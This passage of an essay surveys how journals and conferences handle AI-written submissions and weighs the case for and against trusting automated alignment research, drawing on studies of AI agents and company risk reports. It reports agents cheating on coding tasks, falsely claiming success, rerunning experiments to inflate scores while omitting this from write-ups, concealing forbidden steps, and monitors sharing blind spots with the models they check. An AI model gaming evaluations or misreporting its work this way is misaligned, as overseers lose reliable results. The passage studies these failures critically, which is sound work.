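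arXiv applies its own limit only to the person who submits the paper. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit up to two papers a month, according to the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), who expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns. The lab of five could still post 120 papers a year. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. It is too early to tell whether the limit has helped.

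For 2027, ICLR limits every author to 20 papers. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before, so the cap will affect few people. The organisers find it hard to imagine an author contributing meaningfully to even 20 papers. A second, stricter limit allows each author only one paper written entirely by people who have not published at a major machine learning venue.

About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who was qualified to review. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the program committee, though it adds that many were excellent. About 40% of the submissions without a qualified author came from people who had submitted more than one such paper. Even if the new limit had stopped all of those, it would have removed only about 8% of all submissions.

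That reduction is small next to the growth. If Hiemstra's figure of 60,000 submissions for 2027 is right, ICLR received about three times as many papers as the year before, despite both limits. The total might have been higher without the limits. The organisers also worry that newcomers will get round the one-paper limit by offering authorship to a qualified researcher who did none of the work.

The limit could be awkward for alignment research. Someone who has published only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum counts as a new author at ICLR, even if other researchers respect their work highly. Having one established co-author solves the problem, but an independent researcher may not have one.

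Caps can also lead conferences to reject papers for arbitrary reasons. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) notes that conferences with caps of 7 to 25 papers per author typically reject papers that put an author over the limit, often keeping those with the lowest submission numbers. A student can lose her only paper because her supervisor co-authored too many others. *Accept More, Reject Less* uses 11 years of ICLR data to argue that a better way of choosing which papers to drop could avoid up to 19% of these rejections.

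A more promising approach ties the number of papers to the number of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, and 38% of the roughly 17,000 it received in May 2026 came from authors with no publication record it could find. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), each submission must either come with a qualified reviewer or chair or enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. This should keep the load manageable if it works as planned, but an excellent newcomer without a qualified co-author now depends on the lottery. The policy began in October, so there are no results yet.

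### Rejecting bad papers because they are bad

Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, argues that editors don't need a special rule. Munger, a political scientist who also edits a journal, had received three requests in two months to review papers that he thought were largely AI-written. All three journals required authors to disclose their AI use, but in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. When he told the editors, they said they wouldn't act. Some said their publisher didn't allow them to enforce the policy. He thinks a clear rule that nobody enforces is worse than a vague one, because it puts honest authors at a disadvantage.

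Munger proposes that editors desk-reject papers whose prose falls below the standard of academic research, without needing to mention AI. An editor can do this at once and doesn't have to prove anything about how the author worked. Munger guesses that a full review takes 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' time. On that estimate, an editor who desk-rejects 60 of 100 submissions spends 60 + 40 × 20 = 860 units of time, instead of the 2,000 it would take to send them all for review.

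Munger finds it plausible that journals should run every article through the detector Pangram and decide for themselves how to use the scores. His colleague Drew Dimmery worries that once a detector becomes part of the bureaucracy, it will stay in use even as it becomes less effective. Nakajima and Mizuno's results support his worry, since Pangram missed far more rewrites by the newest LLM they tested than by GPT-5. A rule against bad prose avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting AI use.

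Editors at the journal *Organization Science* already seem to do something similar, judging by how many submissions with AI-sounding abstracts they desk-reject. Nobody checked what the rejected papers contained, so we don't know whether this has improved the journal.

Munger's rule is weak because a paper's prose is a poor guide to its content. Desk rejections also rarely come with detailed reasons, so an author with a sound experiment might never learn that the wording was the problem.

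Some journals combine a cap on submissions with judgements of quality. At the public administration journal JPART, authors can submit three manuscripts a year, but only until editors have desk-rejected two. This discourages people from submitting weak work to see what happens, but still lets careful authors submit all three. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) also gives AI as a reason for its cap. Neither policy has been in place long enough to judge.

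TMLR will raise its standard for research as well as prose. It already asked that a paper go beyond a typical class project. From January, its editors will decide that a paper fails this test if an AI agent could have produced it from a few generic prompts. For interpretability papers, they suggest that authors also build tools that let readers use the findings.

That would keep out a lot of empty papers, but it might also keep out useful safety work. Someone could ask an agent to rerun the sabotage monitor on a newer model and find that the monitor now catches 12 of 50 attempts instead of 41. The study would take a few prompts and show no ambition, but anyone relying on the monitor would need to know the result.

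## What happens when AI writes up alignment research?

If an agent reruns the sabotage monitor and reports that the monitor caught 12 of 50 attempts, it hardly matters who wrote the report, because anyone with the code and the model can repeat the test. Many alignment claims are harder to check, and for some, readers have little besides the text to judge them by.

### What readers can check without trusting the text

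A formal proof depends least on its prose. Suppose the researcher proves that her monitor flags every program that writes to a file outside a permitted list. If she writes the proof in a language such as Lean, software can check each step, so readers don't have to trust her explanation of it. They still have to check that the abstract matches the theorem. If she wrote in the abstract that the monitor "provably catches sabotage", the claim would be wrong, because a model can do a lot of damage by writing only to permitted files.

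If the experiment's code is public, readers can rerun the 50 attempts, and they can also change the prompts or swap in another model to see whether the result holds more widely. They still have to trust the researcher about any runs she left out, and she has to argue in the paper that her staged attempts resemble real sabotage.

Outsiders can check much less when a company evaluates its own unreleased model. They can see whether the report contradicts itself or the company's earlier reports. Once the model is public, they can run similar tests on it, though the released version may have safeguards that the tested one lacked. For everything else, they depend on the company's report or on an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence.

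Conceptual arguments about stronger systems are the hardest to check. Suppose the researcher argues that her monitor may keep working on far more capable models, because hiding sabotage will always take more skill than spotting it. Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the premise. They can also test the premise on existing models, and if the monitor's catches fell from 41 to 12 on a newer model, that would count heavily against it. But a steady catch rate on today's models is only weak evidence about models that nobody has built. The rest of the assessment depends on her wording, including what she means by "hiding" and "skill". An LLM that changes her "may keep working" to "will keep working" gives readers a stronger claim than the one she made.

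### The case against trusting automated alignment research

Some AI developers hope to have AI do much of the alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could produce a persuasive but badly wrong safety assessment. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents help align the next generation of agents, which then help align the one after, with people handing over more of the work each time. At each stage, the researchers produce an overall safety assessment, estimating how likely the next agent is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the agent. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so the argument doesn't depend on deliberate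 sabotage.

Some tasks have a clear test of success, such as writing code for an experiment. Others don't, but people still judge them well. For example, it is hard to define what makes a picture show a bus, yet nearly everyone can recognise one. A task is hard to supervise when it has no clear test of success and people make systematic errors in judging it.

Alignment research contains at least two important tasks of this kind. One is judging how much a measurement reveals about the property that matters. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. The other task is combining many uncertain results into one probability.

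People get such judgements wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Scientists usually correct their mistakes this way. Alignment researchers may not get the chance, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

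Bowkis and colleagues then give several reasons why an AI's errors would be harder to catch than a person's. One is that developers train AI partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. As an invented example, suppose an agent's papers contain 70 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 69 of the 100. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 7 obvious and 24 subtle errors remain. Reviewers now catch about 11 of these 31 and miss about 20.

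The agent has improved, and fewer errors get through. But reviewers who still believe they catch 69% of errors will conclude that only about five remain.

An AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would make this mistake, so few reviewers would check the file name. Later, agents may rely on concepts so unfamiliar that people can't follow the argument. Agents also produce research much faster than people, so reviewers will have less time for each paper.

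Better training could help in two ways, though both have unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but they would struggle to tell whether it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier pieces for people to check, an approach known as scalable oversight. Some pieces will still be difficult to judge, and someone has to combine the results correctly.

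The evidence for this is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today. The claim that AI errors will become harder to catch than human ones is a prediction, and it is weaker for agents that developers train mainly on results a computer can verify.

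Another objection is that an AI that makes persuasive mistakes about alignment should also make them about building stronger AI, and so never become very dangerous. The reply is that bad ideas for improving performance usually show up in the next test score, so developers can discard them, while bad ideas about alignment may look fine until the system is powerful. This seems right for small improvements, but it is less clear that quick tests are enough to get developers to a system far beyond today's.

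### When checkers miss the same errors

The last reason is that checkers' mistakes may be correlated. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of the errors in a paper. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they are copies of the same model and always miss the same errors, the second check catches nothing new and the probability stays at 30%.

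Most pairs of checkers will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that every checker misses the same tenth of errors, and that each independently misses two in nine of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. The table gives the share of errors that all the checkers miss.

| Number of checkers | Independent | Shared blind spot | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
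| 2 | 9% | 14% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% | 30% |

AI checkers are cheap to add, but adding more doesn't catch the errors that all of them miss. If they share a blind spot for one error in ten, that share gets through however many a developer runs, though the developer might expect ten checkers to catch almost everything. People share biases too, but copies of a model also share weights and training data. Even different models may have a lot in common, which would fit Baumann and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers' scores agree with each other much more than with people's. Adding a human checker, or a model from another company, helps only to the extent that the new checker misses different errors.

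Correlation also affects how much a body of research proves. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent writing ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and that all assume the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts at even odds that the successor is scheming, and each paper halves those odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

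Now suppose that there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers tell the reader nothing. The probability of scheming becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

about 50 times as high. A reviewer could go through the papers one by one and find nothing wrong with any of them.

Companies already combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It supports this with four narrower claims, calling such misalignment "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The claims draw on earlier models, training processes designed to go wrong, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

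Four moderately reassuring findings can justify a very reassuring conclusion if they are fairly independent. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from the alignment tests and from experience with earlier models, as far as that experience came from tests. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may find real gaps, but it is badly placed to notice a flaw that Claude models share.

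Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have methods for mapping which pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think these may help. But a map can include only the connections someone has thought of. An LLM that summarizes a large body of research may make connections harder to notice by presenting ten findings as ten separate reasons.

### Where automated alignment research has worked

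Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are the best counterexample so far. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to fix, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from a shared literature survey. Each proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could see and build on one another's results.

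Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and a method raises that to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for each problem, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one benchmark. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

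The main evidence comes from tests on which the agents weren't trying to improve scores. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per problem hidden, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool for provoking misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. They still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark score to improve, the gains didn't carry over.

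The agents also did well against people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

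The study also included a useful check on the write-ups. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't change it to fit the results. A second AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. Human labs could adopt the same rule.

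Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, so the two may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded them, but that figure doesn't include any cheating the monitoring missed. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, while others had built training data to imitate a benchmark or concealed a forbidden step.

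These results don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues don't claim they do. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks can already measure, and they cite the argument about hard-to-supervise tasks as a reason their own setting is safer. People still had to decide what to measure. In this study, "deception" meant that a model, when pressured, states something it privately knows to be false. This definition excludes a model that misleads people using only true statements.

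The study's own wording shows how easily such limits can get lost. Chen and colleagues also published the same experiments on Anthropic's blog, under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which adds "reliably" and leaves out "well-characterized". The blog version describes the test of whether a fix works as "an objective benchmark", where the paper has "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". "Objective" suggests that the benchmark gives the right answer, while "pre-specified" means only that somebody chose it in advance. It isn't known whether an LLM helped write either version, and people also write overconfident titles without LLMs.

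### When agents describe their own research

Agents have done worse on more open-ended questions, and their write-ups haven't always made that clear. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for improving a trained model. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

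GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models reported inflated results because they repeatedly ran nearly identical training jobs and kept the good runs.

Rerunning an experiment and reporting the best result can make a useless method look good. If every run has a true score of 50 and luck shifts the results with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs will score about 53 on average. In the transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

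Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a proofreader looking for false sentences could have passed them. GPT-6 Astra later scored higher, probably because its training data included the human paper. It based its method on that paper's without saying so.

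Chen and colleagues' agents tried the same trick with reruns. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. The hidden benchmark protects against this because a method that gets lucky on one test is unlikely to get lucky on another.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The people who wrote those two papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. One question was about the personas LLMs adopt and how well people can control those personas, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

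| | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents had done all the engineering, and the reviewers liked their literature searches and a few minor findings. But the writing was so bad that Kirgis and colleagues had to ask for more readable versions before the reviews. Even after the rewrite, David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged" and often couldn't tell what the agent had done.

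Some of the hedging came from AI feedback. Each agent could send drafts to its own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even though they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own. It also reports that reviews that also covered the files behind agents' papers revealed three kinds of failure.

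Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents supplied code to reproduce their results. A reader could have rerun the code, got the same numbers and still been misled. In the tabular data paper, for example, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

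Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

People caught the errors in both studies, so these weren't the undetectable mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues fear. But the people who caught them had advantages that a conference reviewer usually lacks. Epoch AI's researchers could read the models' transcripts, and Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers had spent months on the same question.

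### When readers can't see the evidence

Readers of a company's risk report are in an even weaker position. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which the evaluator METR could read. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

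METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was true of that figure but understated how close the company was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, and also think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

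There is no evidence that AI drafting caused the understatement. People can choose the more comfortable side of a round number without AI. An AI checker might also have missed it, since 1.97 is less than 2.

METR had found a different kind of problem in Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. An attentive outsider could have raised that objection from the public text because it concerns the reasoning, but nobody could have found the 1.97 from that text.

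METR also spent 11 weeks making its own estimate, for which it interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

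Readers can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That motive is reasonable, especially if faster progress is itself a risk, but as a result readers have to take METR's word for much of the finding. METR did at least have the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

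Outside reviewers don't always get such good terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. But Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

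Confidentiality may justify many of these limits, but it is a weak excuse for "not yet by a factor of 2". The private wording is now public, so Anthropic could presumably have printed it in August and shown readers how close the estimate was.
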